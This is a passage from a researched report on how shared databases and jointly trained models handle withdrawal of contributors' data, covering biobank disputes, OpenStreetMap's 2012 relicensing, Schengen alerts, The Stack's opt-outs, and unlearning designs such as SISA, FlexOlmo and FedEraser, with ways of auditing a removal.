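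Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, found out in 2003 when she attended a student's presentation at the university and asked whether he had permission to use the blood. The tribe barred the university's researchers from its land, and lawsuits followed. Therese Markow, the geneticist who had led the work, said that the consent covered it. After years of argument over procedure, the two sides settled in April 2010. The university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members, return the remaining blood, and help the tribe in other ways.

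Because the parties settled, no court decided whether a tribe can withdraw samples that its members gave individually. The settlement did return the samples to the community, which could then decide what to do with them, an option that UK Biobank doesn't offer. It couldn't undo the two dozen or so articles that researchers had already published from the samples.

The dispute also shows that an individual right to withdraw can fail to prevent harm to a group. A paper about inbreeding in a named tribe affects members who never gave blood, and removing the donors' names doesn't protect those members because the claim is about the tribe. If 150 of 200 donors had withdrawn individually, the other 50 samples might have been enough to continue studying the whole tribe's ancestry.

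### The Lacks family's seat

In 1951 doctors in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman with cervical cancer, without her knowledge. She died that year, but the cells, called HeLa, kept dividing, and laboratories around the world now use them. In March 2013 European scientists published the HeLa genome online without asking her living descendants, though the sequence could reveal information about their health. The scientists took it down after the family objected.

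Full withdrawal was impossible because many laboratories had HeLa cells, and any of them with a sequencing machine could have produced the genome again. NIH negotiated with the Lacks family over access, and in August 2013 they agreed to put the genome in a controlled database. Researchers must apply for access, use the data only for biomedical research, and not contact the family. A six-member group reviews the applications, and two of its first members came from the family.

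The family's power is limited. It holds two of the group's six seats, so it can be outvoted, and the group only advises the director of NIH, who makes the decision. NIH could require deposits from scientists it funds but could only encourage others to follow the same procedure. The group also can't recall data from someone who already has them. Still, the arrangement gives relatives a continuing say over a resource that nobody can take apart, without requiring them to show that they own it. Hospitals whose joint model has been published or widely copied might find a seat on a similar group more useful than a right of deletion they can't enforce.

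### What the CARE principles would ask of a model

In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They respond to the older FAIR principles, which help people share data by calling for it to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The CARE principles address whom that sharing serves and who may decide about it.

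- **Collective benefit** means that Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
- **Authority to control** means that they should govern data about their people, lands and resources, including data that others hold.
- **Responsibility** requires those who use the data to explain how the use supports the people concerned and to build up their ability to manage data themselves.
- **Ethics** puts their rights and wellbeing first at every stage, and asks for records of where data came from and what limits apply to later use.

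CARE is not law and doesn't specify what happens when a community withdraws. But authority to control would mean little if it ended once training began. Porter and colleagues' example of a community that withdraws its approval for a diabetes model raises this problem.

Suppose 400 of the delirium consortium's 10,000 records concern members of one Indigenous community, 250 at hospital A, 100 at B and 50 at C. The community's council approved the training but now withdraws its approval. The hospitals first have to find the 400 records, which they can do only if they recorded who belonged to the community. That list is sensitive, so somebody has to protect it, and the community would have good reason to want control of it too.

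Suppose 30 of the 400 members disagree with the council and want their records to stay in. Data protection law lets patients insist on leaving a training set, but not on being included in one. The hospitals could therefore promise the council in advance to exclude everyone, and the 30 would have no claim against that. It is harder to say whether the council should have this power, particularly over members who live far away and don't take part in its elections. An agreement would at least have to name the body that speaks for the community and specify how it makes decisions.

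If the hospitals retrained without the 400 records, the model might predict delirium less accurately for the community's patients, and the hospitals would have to ask the council whether doctors should use it on them at all. Deleting the records doesn't settle this, because a model can make predictions about people whose data it wasn't trained on. A community that objects to being profiled also needs a rule on use, which might bar the consortium from publishing comparisons between the community and other patients.

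### What the five hospitals could borrow

If the delirium consortium's 10,000 patients withdrew at the same rate as UK Biobank's volunteers, about 40 would eventually withdraw fully. At NUKLEUS's rate, about 74 would. A consortium that retrains on a schedule could handle either number without extra training runs. But volunteers who agreed to join a study may be less likely to withdraw than patients whose hospital used their records without asking each of them. The departure of a hospital or a community would also remove hundreds or thousands of records at once.

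The hospitals could copy UK Biobank's withdrawal tiers. "No further access" would keep a patient's later admissions out of the data, and "no further use" would keep the whole record out of the next training run. Neither changes the model already in service, so the hospitals would need to add a fourth option that does, with a deadline for carrying it out.

They could also copy the way the platform enforces a withdrawal. In a federation, the server could refuse to send the next version of the model to any hospital that hadn't processed the current list of withdrawals. A hospital might still falsely confirm that it had done so, as some of UK Biobank's researchers may have done, but it couldn't forget to process the list. A trusted third party like the one in Greifswald could manage the list so that hospital E doesn't learn the names of hospital A's patients.

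Returning the material would not work for a jointly trained model. Arizona State University could return the Havasupai's blood samples because each vial held one person's blood and could be destroyed without affecting the others. Nobody can divide a jointly trained model's weights by contributor, and giving hospital A a copy would leave its patients' influence in the original. Laboratories also use up donated tissue over time, even if nobody withdraws it, while a file of weights stays complete however often people copy it.

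## How have shared databases handled contributors who disagree?

Biobanks mostly deal with one donor's sample or record at a time. In a shared database, contributors also edit each other's entries, so removing one person's work can damage what someone else built on it, much as hospital A's first update carries over into hospital B's second. Three databases have handled removal differently. OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world that volunteers draw, removed the work of contributors who did not agree to a new licence. In the Schengen Information System, which European police and border authorities use to share alerts, only the state that entered an alert can delete it. The Stack, a collection of source code for training language models, lets developers opt out of later versions.

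### OpenStreetMap asks everyone

In 2012 OpenStreetMap moved from a Creative Commons licence to the Open Database License. Both require people who publish an adapted version to share it on the same terms, but Creative Commons wrote its licence for creative works. The OpenStreetMap Foundation, which runs the project, gives the poor fit with data as the reason for the switch in *Licence/About The Licence Change*. The Foundation had to ask every contributor for permission because the old terms did not allow a change of licence, according to *A sensible proposal*, by a mapper who posts as Unusual User Name (2011).

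The Foundation's members voted in December 2009 on whether to put the new licence to the community. Of 270 members, 132 voted for it, 16 voted against, and 122 did not vote. Most mappers don't belong to the Foundation, so they had no vote. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Open Database License/Implementation Plan*, existing contributors could accept the new terms from August 2010 and had to accept or decline before editing from April 2011. From June 2011, those who had not accepted could no longer edit. Although no mapper could stop the change, a majority could not relicense the roads an objector had drawn.

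The project treated people who never answered like people who refused. Many early mappers had drifted away, so silence put more roads at risk than refusal did. Poole (2011), in *Affect of Remapping on Contributor Terms Acceptance (Numbers!)*, counted 764,439 roads at risk because of refusers in September 2011, and 1,668,481 because of mappers who had not replied. Refusers put more points at risk, 32.3 million compared with 23.6 million for mappers who had not replied. For Australia, Unusual User Name (2011), in *Remapping is boring*, estimated that only about half the map was compatible with the new licence. A quarter came from 44 refusers and the rest from about 1,500 people who had not answered, who were signing up at around 0.22 per cent a week. At that pace, reaching them all would have taken more than eight years.

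### Which edits depended on a refuser?

OpenStreetMap stores points, roads that join points in a fixed order, and labels such as a road's name or type. It also keeps every past version of each, with the name of the mapper who saved it.

The strictest rule would have removed every object that a refuser had ever touched. Mappers who drafted alternatives on the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Open Data License/What is clean?* called this the safe approach. But under this rule, a road that other people had drawn and improved for years would have been removed because a refuser once corrected a spelling. The alternative was to ask how much of the refuser's work remained in the current version. If a refuser had named a café and somebody else had replaced the name, none of the refuser's work was left to remove.

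The project had to decide whether to undo deletions made by people who refused the new licence. Suppose Anna adds a point, Ben deletes it, and both refuse. Undoing Anna's work means removing the point, but undoing Ben's means restoring it. The drafters concluded that a deletion never needs to be undone.

Their page was not the final rule. Ramm (2012), in *Licence redaction ready to begin*, a message to someone who wanted a summary for a lawyer, described it as early brainstorming. Ramm thought the outcome mattered more than the algorithm. If anyone could show that a refuser's protected work was still in the map, the project would have to fix it. Ramm also ran the tool that showed mappers which objects were at risk, and Ramm (2011), in *New rules for OSMI license change view*, listed the rules it used:

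- An unlabelled point is clean if an agreeing mapper has since moved it.
- A refuser's label does no harm if it is gone from the current version.
- A point that a refuser added to a road does no harm if the road no longer includes it.

The rule on moved points is the most doubtful. In *An example of the complications inherent in determining tainted ways*, Groom (2011) joined an argument about a road that a refuser had created by splitting a longer one. Agreeing mappers had saved the last 20 versions, and one of them had checked that every point had moved since. Groom asked whether anyone knew what source they had used to move each point. A mapper who traces a new aerial photograph replaces the refuser's work, while one who moves the line two metres still relies on it, and the edit history looks the same either way. Some mappers seem to have exploited this, as one complained after the removal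 that others had "rescued" data by shifting many points a small fixed distance.

### What the program did

A program removed the work of mappers who had not agreed to the licence terms. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Licence and Legal FAQ/Rebuild Plan* limited the program to objects with at least one such mapper in their history, and anyone could propose test cases for it. There were exceptions in both directions. Some people had rejected the terms but declared their edits free for all to use, and some edits were automatic, such as expanding "Rd" to "Road". Volunteers listed these cases on the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Quick History Service* page, and the Foundation's Licensing Working Group decided which exceptions to honour.

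An example in the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Open Database License/Changes in the API* follows a single point:

1. An agreeing mapper marks a restaurant.
2. A refuser adds that it serves pizza.
3. Another agreeing mapper adds its name, Luigi's.
4. The program saves a new version with the restaurant and the name but without the pizza, and hides versions 2 and 3.

Version 3 disappears even though its author agreed, because it repeats information from the contributor who refused. When the program deleted a whole point, it also set the coordinates to zero, because the deleted entry would otherwise still have shown where that contributor had placed the point.

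The hidden versions stayed in the database, where moderators could see them, and anyone could still download the last full copy of the map under the old licence. The project had little reason to go further, because the contributors who refused had objected to the new licence, not to the map keeping their work. Hiding a record this way would not be enough for a patient who wants it deleted.

### A road with three authors

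Suppose Rita draws Mill Lane with four points and labels it a residential street. Sam moves three of the points to match an aerial photograph, and Tess renames the road Station Road. Sam and Tess accept the new licence, but Rita doesn't.

| Part of the road | Whose work the current version contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three moved points | Sam's | They stay |
| Fourth point | Rita's | Deleted |
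| Label "residential street" | Rita's | Removed |
| Name "Station Road" | Tess's | Clean, but lost with the road |
| The road that joins the points | Rita created it | Deleted |

Under the draft rule, a road is deleted if a refuser created it, so three unconnected points remain on the map. Complaints after the removal suggest that the program did the same. A Romanian mapper wrote that when a refuser had split a road drawn by an agreeing mapper, the program deleted the new half because the refuser had technically created it.

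If Sam had drawn the road and Rita had only renamed it, the road would have survived. But the program did not always restore what an agreeing mapper had written. Ramm (2012), in *Why redaction bot deletes tags set in first version by CT-accepted user?*, discussed a road that an agreeing mapper had labelled residential and a refuser had relabelled as another type of minor road. The program removed the label altogether, and Ramm accepted that restoring the original label might have been better.

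### How much was lost, and who repaired it

The program ran in July 2012. OpenStreetMap's *Automated redactions complete* (2012) reported that more than 99 per cent of the data remained and that Poland and Australia were the worst affected. Unusual User Name's estimate for Australia dates from eight months earlier, and mappers had since been redrawing the affected areas, so the final loss there was probably well below half, though it was still severe. In comments on the announcement of the program's launch (OpenStreetMap, 2012), one mapper complained that large parts of Sydney were missing, and another that everything in their part of Poland had gone.

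The 99 per cent figure is also a poor measure of how useful the remaining map was. Collinson (2012), in *Critical Mass for license change-over*, calculated before the removal that three refusers and the anonymous edits accounted for 10.4 million of the map's 1.2 billion points, or about 0.86 per cent. Most of these came from two bulk uploads, one of places of interest and one of boundaries. A commenter pointed out that a straight main road may need only two points, while a winding footpath may have 200. A town can therefore keep nearly all its points and lose the road that leads to it. Averages also hid local damage in the hospital experiments.

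The program also mistakenly processed Poland without the list of permitted edits at first, according to *Redaction progress*, a message on the project's mailing list. The team was able to reverse the changes and run Poland again later because the program had never overwritten the old versions. A consortium that overwrites its model when it removes a party's data could not recover from such an error.

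The volunteers who stayed repaired the map by redrawing roads from aerial photographs and their own surveys, and were not allowed to copy from the old map. Ten years later, Zverik (2022), in *Happy ODbL Planet Anniversary!*, recalled that they had to do some mapping twice but that the work went better than expected. A trained model would be harder to repair this way because nobody can see which piece is missing.

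The Licensing Working Group settled disputes about individual objects, and some mappers found its decisions unpredictable. *Very not happy* (Zaborowski, 2012) complained that nobody knew in advance what the group would treat as clean. Zaborowski recalled, with some hesitation, that a member of the group had decided to keep certain objects and apparently changed his mind the same day. On 3 September the group recommended that the licence change go ahead. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's board approved it two days later, and the *20120905 Board Meeting Agenda/Minutes* (2012) list four of the seven board members as present.

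The new terms let two-thirds of active mappers change the licence again, so they can outvote a future objector and the project will not have to delete that person's roads.

### The Schengen Information System: only the author may delete

Countries use alerts in the Schengen Information System to ask police in other countries to arrest someone, look for a missing person or watch for a stolen car. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1862* (2018), which covers police alerts, the state that enters an alert is responsible for its accuracy and lawfulness, and no other state may change or delete it. This prevents one country from quietly cancelling another's search and makes clear who must answer for an error. The weakness is that the state that made the error is also the first to judge it.

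Suppose Italy enters an alert asking other countries to check on a man discreetly, and Belgium finds evidence that Italy has the wrong man.

1. Belgium must tell Italy as soon as possible, and within two working days at the latest.
2. Italy must check the alert and, if necessary, correct or delete it without delay.
3. If the two still disagree two months after the evidence came to light, Belgium must take the matter to the data protection authorities of the countries concerned and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. They decide it together.

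Until then the alert stays in force. For some alerts, including this kind, Belgium can ask for a flag, which under the European Union regulation suspends the alert's validity within Belgium. Belgium's police would then not act on the alert, while police in every other country still would. But a flag needs a particular ground, such as a conflict with Belgian law, and a suspicion that Italy has made a mistake may not be enough. The hospitals could use a similar rule, so that a hospital that distrusts the delirium model after a disputed deletion could stop using it on its own wards without making the other four do the same.

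The man named in the alert has a stronger position than Belgium in one respect. He can ask any participating country to show him his data, correct errors and erase data that a state has stored unlawfully. A country that did not enter the alert must give the issuing country a chance to comment before telling him what the alert contains, and the authorities may withhold information to protect an investigation. He can also go to court in any member state, and the states have agreed to enforce each other's final decisions. A Belgian court could therefore order the erasure of an Italian alert that the Belgian police could not erase themselves.

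The subject of an alert has to know about it before he can seek its deletion, and a discreet check is meant to keep him from finding out. Deletion also can't undo a search or an arrest that has already happened, although he can claim compensation.

### The Stack: out of the next version

In 2022 BigCode, a research collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released The Stack, a dataset of code from public repositories (project folders) on the code-hosting site GitHub. BigCode chose code whose licences let others reuse it with few conditions. Those licences did not require an opt-out, but BigCode offered developers one because it wanted them to have a say even where the law gave them none.

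Developers could enter their GitHub username into a search tool called "Am I in The Stack" to see which of their repositories the collection included. To ask for removal, they opened a public request on GitHub from their own account, which let BigCode check whether the requester owned the repository. This check shows who controls a repository but not who wrote every line in it. If someone else had copied a programmer's code into another project, the programmer could remove only their own copy.

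Few developers asked BigCode to remove their code from The Stack. Before training a model on the second edition, BigCode accepted removal requests until 20 November 2023. It then removed 22,066 of about three billion files, or fewer than ten in every million. The removed files came from 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations. Many developers had probably never heard of The Stack, so the low number doesn't show that nearly all of them approved.

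BigCode carried out the requests by publishing new versions of the dataset. Version 1.1 left out the code of people who had asked by 15 November 2022, and version 1.2 also left out the code of those who had asked by 9 February 2023. People who download The Stack must agree to replace their copy with the latest usable version. BigCode can't inspect their computers, so it has to trust them to do this, as UK Biobank had to trust researchers to delete records when they still kept them on their own machines.

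When developers asked BigCode to remove their code, it did not change the models it had already trained. BigCode trained SantaCoder, released in December 2022, on version 1.1 of its dataset, The Stack, and StarCoder, released in May 2023, on version 1.2. If a developer with a popular Python project asked to leave in January 2023, StarCoder's training data would not include the project, but SantaCoder had probably already been trained on it, and anyone can still download SantaCoder. In a joint training agreement, this would be exclusion from future training with a published cut-off date, which lets developers work out which models their request will affect.

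### Three rules compared

| | OpenStreetMap in 2012 | Schengen Information System | The Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may delete | The Foundation, for anyone who had not agreed | Only the state that entered the alert | BigCode, when a developer asks |
| Effect of silence | The work goes | The alert stays for its normal term | The code stays |
| Work built on the deleted part | The program removes it if it still contains the refuser's work | Police action already taken stands, with a right to claim compensation | Trained models stay unchanged |
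| Who settles disputes | The Licensing Working Group, with the board approving the overall change | Data protection authorities or a court | BigCode |

Much of the difference in how much data these projects lost comes from how they treated people who didn't respond. OpenStreetMap lost roads all over the world partly because thousands of people never answered an email, while The Stack lost almost nothing because it kept data from people who had never heard of it. The five hospitals would face the same choice if using the delirium model for a new purpose required fresh permission from 10,000 patients. Many would not reply, and some would have died, so a rule that removed the records of everyone who didn't answer could remove more than all the refusals together.

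Only the Schengen system sends disputes to someone outside the database. OpenStreetMap's working group wanted to keep as much of the map as it lawfully could, and BigCode wanted a large dataset, so both judged requests that went against their own interests. There is little sign that either abused this position, and an outside judge would have been a heavy burden for a volunteer project. The stakes are higher in the Schengen system because an entry can lead to someone's arrest.

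All three databases could act on an objection because they recorded who had contributed what: a mapper's name on each version, a state on each alert, an account on each repository. A trained model has no such record by default. The hospitals can list who took part in each training round and which records each one used. That list would show which versions of the model a withdrawal affects, but not which part of the parameters came from hospital A, unless the hospitals had chosen a design that keeps contributions separate. Even OpenStreetMap's complete edit history could not show whether a mapper had replaced a refuser's line or only moved it slightly. In federated averaging, every hospital starts each round from the shared model, so every update after the first round partly adjusts what other hospitals contributed earlier.

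## Can a model be built so that one party can leave alone, and can the others check?

Once federated averaging has mixed the hospitals' contributions, removing hospital A's requires retraining the model or accepting an approximation. A consortium can avoid this by keeping the contributions separate from the start. This usually lowers accuracy somewhat, but a party can then leave without the others doing any work. The others' files also stay the same, which makes the removal much easier to check.

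### One shard per hospital

The best-known design of this kind is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues presented in 2021.

1. The operator divides the training records at random into S groups, called shards, and puts each record in only one.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange nothing.
3. For a new case, every model makes a prediction and the majority wins.
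4. When somebody asks for deletion, the operator retrains only the model whose shard held the record.

The operator can also train each model on one slice of its shard at a time and save a copy of the model before each slice. Retraining then starts from the last copy trained without the record. For a single request, this makes retraining at most 1.5 times as fast on average.

Sharding saves less retraining as requests accumulate. With S shards, k random requests all miss a given shard with probability (1 − 1/S)^k, so the operator should expect to retrain a share 1 − (1 − 1/S)^k of the models. With 20 shards, ten requests affect about 40 per cent of the models and fifty affect about 92 per cent. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the saving disappears once there are more than about three times as many requests as shards.

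A hospital can leave without any retraining if each shard holds records from only one hospital. If the consortium scattered its 10,000 records at random over 20 shards, each would contain about 25 of hospital E's 500 records, and E's departure would mean retraining all 20 models. With one hospital per shard and 500 records in each, A would have eight shards, B six, C three, D two and E one, so the consortium would only have to delete E's model. Individual patients' requests still follow the formula, and only the patient's own hospital has to retrain.

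Sharding reduces accuracy more on some tasks than on others. With 20 random shards, Bourtoule and colleagues lost less than two percentage points on simple tasks such as reading house numbers. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories of photographs, they measured how often the right label was among the model's five best guesses. A single model scored 92.87 per cent, and sharding lowered this by about 16 points on average because each shard had too few examples of each category. Averaging the models' predicted probabilities instead of counting votes reduced the loss to about 12 points. When the researchers started each model from one pretrained on public images, ten shards lowered the same measure by less than one point in a test with a hundred categories.

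These experiments used shuffled data, so every shard resembled the others. Hospitals' data differ, and a vote can override what only one hospital's model has learned. If only hospital E has treated patients with a rare form of delirium, its one model may recognise the next case and be outvoted 19 to 1. Bourtoule and colleagues also considered grouping the data of people likely to request deletion, which would reduce retraining further. They warn that this could harm fairness, because people whom models treat badly may be the most likely to withdraw.

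### A module for each data owner

The language model in *FlexOlmo* keeps the owners' contributions separate, though they share a common base. The researchers simulated the data owners using seven collections of text, such as news, program code and Reddit posts.

1. They trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, or word fragments, of public web text.
2. For each owner, they copied part of every layer of this model and trained the copy on the owner's text. The original stayed frozen but ran alongside, so that the copy learned to work with it.
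3. They also trained a list of numbers for each owner that represents its kind of text.
4. They put all the modules and lists together without further joint training. At each layer, a router compares the current token with every list and uses the four modules that fit best.

The combined model scored 52.4 on average across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier way of merging separately trained models. A smaller version with four modules, one of them public, scored 47.8 with the data kept apart. A conventional model of the same type, trained on all the data together, scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with about twice as much.

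To remove an owner, the operator deletes that owner's module and list. When the researchers did this with the news module, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks.

Removing an owner's module leaves the public base unchanged, including anything it learned from copies of the owner's material on the open web. If the romance authors' guild contributed a module and later withdrew it, the base might still have learned from pirated copies of the novels. An optional last step can also leave a fainter trace of an owner's data. The researchers tuned the router on public texts that resembled each owner's collection, chosen by a classifier trained on the private data. A strict removal would therefore repeat the tuning without the owner who left. Skipping the step lowered the average score only from 52.4 to 51.3.

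Deleting a module also leaves any copies of it intact. The researchers gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted how many were completed almost exactly in at least one of ten attempts. A model trained on the mathematical texts did this for 1.6 per cent of the documents, the combined model for 0.7 per cent, and the public model, which was not trained on them, for 0.1 per cent. The researchers recommend that owners of sensitive data train their modules with differential privacy.

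Removing a whole module protects the people whose data remain better than retraining does. Anyone who had the full set of modules could have deleted one themselves, so they learn nothing new from the smaller model. The removal therefore passes the test that Cohen and colleagues proposed for protecting people who have not asked for deletion. When a single patient asks for deletion, the remaining patients do not get this protection, because the hospital has to retrain its module on their records.

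The main drawback for the five hospitals is that each module learns only from its owner's data and the public base. Hospital E joined because its 500 records were too few, and its module would still have only those 500.

### Private output layers and retrieval

The drug companies in MELLODDY kept only the last part of the network, the head, private, so a company that left could delete its own head but not what the shared trunk had learned from its data. Chen and Shu recommend a shared network with a small add-on for each hospital, called an adapter, which the consortium could drop or retrain. This design has the same weakness if the hospitals trained the shared network together. If they take the shared network from a public model and freeze it, an adapter works much like a FlexOlmo module.

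Retrieval keeps the data out of the model's parameters. The system searches a store of documents for those relevant to a question and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. Porter and colleagues point out that unlearning then mostly means deleting documents, and they prefer retrieval for data for which consent may change, if it performs well enough. But prompt histories, search logs and any fine-tuning data may still contain the patient's details.

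Retrieval suits questions about what the records contain. It could also produce a delirium score if the system found the 50 most similar past patients and reported how many became delirious. Deleting a record would then take effect from the next answer. But the hospitals would have to either pool their records or send each new patient's details to one another for comparison, and they chose federated learning partly to avoid that kind of exchange.

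| Design | What goes when hospital A leaves | What may remain | Work for the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shards filled from one hospital each | A's models | Nothing in the other models | None |
| A module for each hospital | A's module and its entry in the router | Public text in the base, and a faint trace if the hospitals tuned the router together | None, or a short retuning |
| Private output layers | A's output layer | Whatever the shared layers learned from A | None, unless they retrain the shared layers |
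| Retrieval | A's documents | Logs, past answers and any fine-tuning | None |
| Ordinary federated averaging | Nothing without a further step | Everything the model learned from A | Retraining, or help with an approximate method |

### Reusing the updates that stayed on the server

A consortium that has already used federated averaging can still save some work if its server kept the hospitals' updates. FedEraser, the method in *Federated Unlearning* (2020), stores them at regular intervals, for instance every second round. After A leaves, the server goes back to the start and repeats four steps for each stored round:

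1. The remaining hospitals train briefly on their own records, starting from the current rebuilt model.
2. The server keeps the direction of each new update but stretches it to the length of the update that the same hospital sent in the original training.
3. It averages the stretched updates.
4. It applies the average to the model and moves on to the next stored round.

Suppose B's stored update had a length of 0.30 and its short new run produces an update of length 0.10. The server multiplies the new update by three, so the model moves as far as before, in a direction that A's data no longer influence. B does only a fraction of the original training. The method fails if the server discarded the original updates, as McMahan and colleagues advised, or used secure aggregation and never saw them separately.

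Researchers disagree about how much time this saves. Fraboni, Innocenti and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of Federated Unlearning on Collaborative Prostate Segmentation*, matched retraining in 250 rounds instead of 500. Chen and Shu timed FedEraser on four sets of medical images. It ran at 0.6 to 1.1 times the speed of retraining and was slower on three of the four.

A much faster method, from *Federated Unlearning Made Practical* (2025), takes an update from the departing hospital, reverses its sign, scales it and applies it to the model. Chen and Shu found this 22 to 26 times as fast as retraining, but on images of polyps it left more trace of the hospital's data than FedEraser did. They measured this with a membership inference attack, which would score 0.5 if the removal had left no trace. The attack scored 0.705 against the reversed updates and 0.505 against FedEraser. On images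 of blood cells the scores were similar, at 0.549 and 0.557.

Chen and Shu would choose the method based on how difficult the request is. A consortium could use an update that takes little computation when other hospitals have similar cases, and retrain fully when the departing hospital was the only one with cases of a certain condition. Porter and colleagues recommend full retraining for small models. A delirium model is small enough for that, so the computation would be less of an obstacle than getting four other hospitals to take part.

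### What Apertus does with opt-outs and deletion requests

The developers of Apertus, a Swiss open language model, removed personal data before training and respected websites' opt-outs "even retroactively", according to *Apertus*, an announcement from EPFL, the Lausanne university that helped to develop the model. If a website had begun to refuse AI crawlers after the developers collected its pages, they left those pages out, a rule also described in The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model*. The rule is generous to website owners, but it doesn't cover objections made after training starts.

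The Swiss National AI Institute (SNAI) publishes a filter to handle later deletion requests. *Apertus*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, quotes the model's use policy, which says that SNAI regularly provides a file of hash values that users "can apply as an output filter". A hash is a short code computed from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same code, but nobody can read the text back from the code. The filter hashes what the model writes and removes anything that matches the list. Because the file contains hashes instead of names, SNAI can distribute it without openly listing the people who asked for deletion.

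The filter removes nothing from Apertus itself, and each user has to download the file and switch the filter on. Exact hashes also miss small differences in wording, since "born on 4 May 1961" and "born 4 May 1961" give different hashes unless the filter first puts both into a standard form. Plain hashes of short items can be reversed. If the file contained a plain hash of a Swiss phone number, anyone could hash all possible numbers and find the one on the list. In *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) add that users have often got round such filters, and they doubt that filters can be more than an emergency measure when everything else is disproportionate.

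Deletion requests could take full effect in a model trained from scratch. In an interview published by the Swiss IT company ti&m, the project announced two releases a year, an extension of the existing model and, towards the end of the year, a new foundation model. Only the new foundation model could leave out data that the old one had learned.

Apertus's developers used public data, so they had no partner that could leave. The useful part of their approach for a consortium is the cutoff date, after which opt-outs no longer affect the training data. If a hospital objects after that date but knows when the model will next be trained from scratch, it also knows how long only a filter will enforce its objection.

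### What a test of the model can show

The prostate study by Fraboni and colleagues gives an example of a test that works. They divided 266 MRI scans from public datasets among four simulated centres and trained a shared model to outline the prostate. One centre had 23 scans, all taken with a coil inside the rectum, which makes the images look different. They removed this centre in several ways and scored how well the model's outlines matched those drawn by experts, with 100 as a perfect match. They scored the model on new scans from the remaining centres and on the removed centre's training scans.

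| After removing the centre | Score at the remaining centres | Score on the removed centre's scans |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 84.7 | 62.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the remaining centres | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Recombining the others' stored updates without retraining | 84.9 | 84.4 |
| FedEraser | 84.6 | 60.5 |
| Restarting from an early version with added noise | 84.6 | 58.3 |

A model that had never seen the removed centre's scans scored 62.2 on them. A model fine-tuned for 500 further rounds without that centre still scored 84.5, so it had kept much of what it had learned there. The remaining centres would not have noticed, because their own scores were about the same either way. Recombining the stored updates did no better, because those updates already carried the removed centre's influence. Restarting from an early version worked, and *SIFU*, by Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues,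 develops that method for several departures in a row.

The test worked because the removed centre's images were unusual. But Chen and Shu found that a model retrained without one hospital's data still outlined polyps in that hospital's images almost as well as before. A high score in that case would not show whether the hospital's data had been removed, because the model could have learned the same skill from the other hospitals.

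Comparing parameters doesn't settle whether a model was retrained without a party's data, because the same data can produce different parameters and, as Bourtoule and colleagues add, different data can produce the same ones. Membership inference is more sensitive, but Chen and Shu's first version of the attack found almost nothing. They found traces only when they tested each record separately and calibrated the attack against retrained models. If an auditor has to retrain the model for that calibration, the check saves no work.

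Relearning speed can mislead in the same way, because a model can recover material quickly even if it had really lost it. Chen and Shu removed a whole category of images and then trained briefly on it again. Three passes over the data restored it, even in models they had retrained from scratch without it, because the features those models had learned from other categories were enough.

### Who could audit a removal

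Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRUNE*, describe a removal involving a data holder who requests it, a model owner who must carry it out, and an auditor, such as a regulator or certification body. The owner may lie to avoid the cost of real unlearning, and the auditor can query the model but cannot see its parameters. Li and colleagues conclude that retraining is a poor standard for such an auditor. A retrained model often gives the same answers about the withdrawn data as the original, so an owner who did nothing can claim to have retrained.

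One proposal is a small patch that makes the model answer wrongly on the withdrawn record and leaves its other answers almost unchanged. An auditor could check this with a single question. But the patch would be a poor choice for patients, because if the person who asked for deletion returned to hospital with a similar record, the delirium model would be built to misjudge them. The patch also has to be fitted to the area around the record, so the operator would permanently keep something derived from the data it was supposed to forget.

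An auditor with more access can check the process instead of the model. Bourtoule and colleagues also rely on the process, since their evidence of unlearning is a training procedure that guarantees the result if the operator follows it correctly. The check is simple when a design keeps contributions separate. Each hospital could publish a hash of its module when it joins. After A leaves, the auditor would confirm that the remaining files still match their hashes and that A's file is gone. The auditor would then send the same test cases to those files and to the system used on the wards, and compare the answers. These checks would not show whether B had secretly used A's records to train its module, or whether somebody had kept a copy of A's module.

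Federated averaging is harder to audit because the records stay in the hospitals. An auditor would need to watch the new run or inspect logs from every site. Repeating the run may not reproduce the same parameters, because parallel computing can introduce small random differences. Porter and colleagues recommend the record-keeping such an audit would need: a register of model versions, a list of the data behind each, and a log that staff can add to but not alter. If a vendor hosts the model and keeps the weights, the hospital may have to accept the vendor's written assurance or technical evidence.

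Choosing an auditor involves a conflict of interest. The hospital that left has the strongest reason to check carefully, but it could use the old and new versions of the model to learn about the other hospitals' patients. The remaining hospitals benefit if the old model is kept. A data protection authority can demand access but cannot monitor every retraining. An independent office like the one in Greifswald that manages consent for the German Covid studies could do routine checks, if the hospitals paid for it jointly and none could dismiss it alone.

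Auditors sometimes plant invented records, called canaries, in training data and later test whether the model has memorised them. Hospitals can do this because, unlike outsiders, they control their own records before training starts. Hospital A could add a few invented patients with odd combinations of symptoms, and if the model still recognised them after A's removal, the removal would have failed. If the model didn't recognise them, that would prove little, because Grasshoff and colleagues report that such tests often miss memorised data and depend heavily on how the auditor designs them. The other hospitals would also have to agree to train a medical model on a few false patients.

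Grasshoff and colleagues found no standard way to verify approximate unlearning. They also see legal obstacles to searching a model for one person, because the GDPR doesn't require operators to collect extra information just to identify someone, and the search may expose other people. They worry that operators will use this as a loophole to refuse requests because they cannot find the person in the model.

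### Models in the dark

Even a perfect, audited removal covers only the copies that the auditor knows about. Grasshoff and colleagues use the term "models in the dark" for models derived from other models without enough transparency to trace them. Companies and researchers constantly adapt, combine and pass on models, and each usually knows only the organisations one step away.

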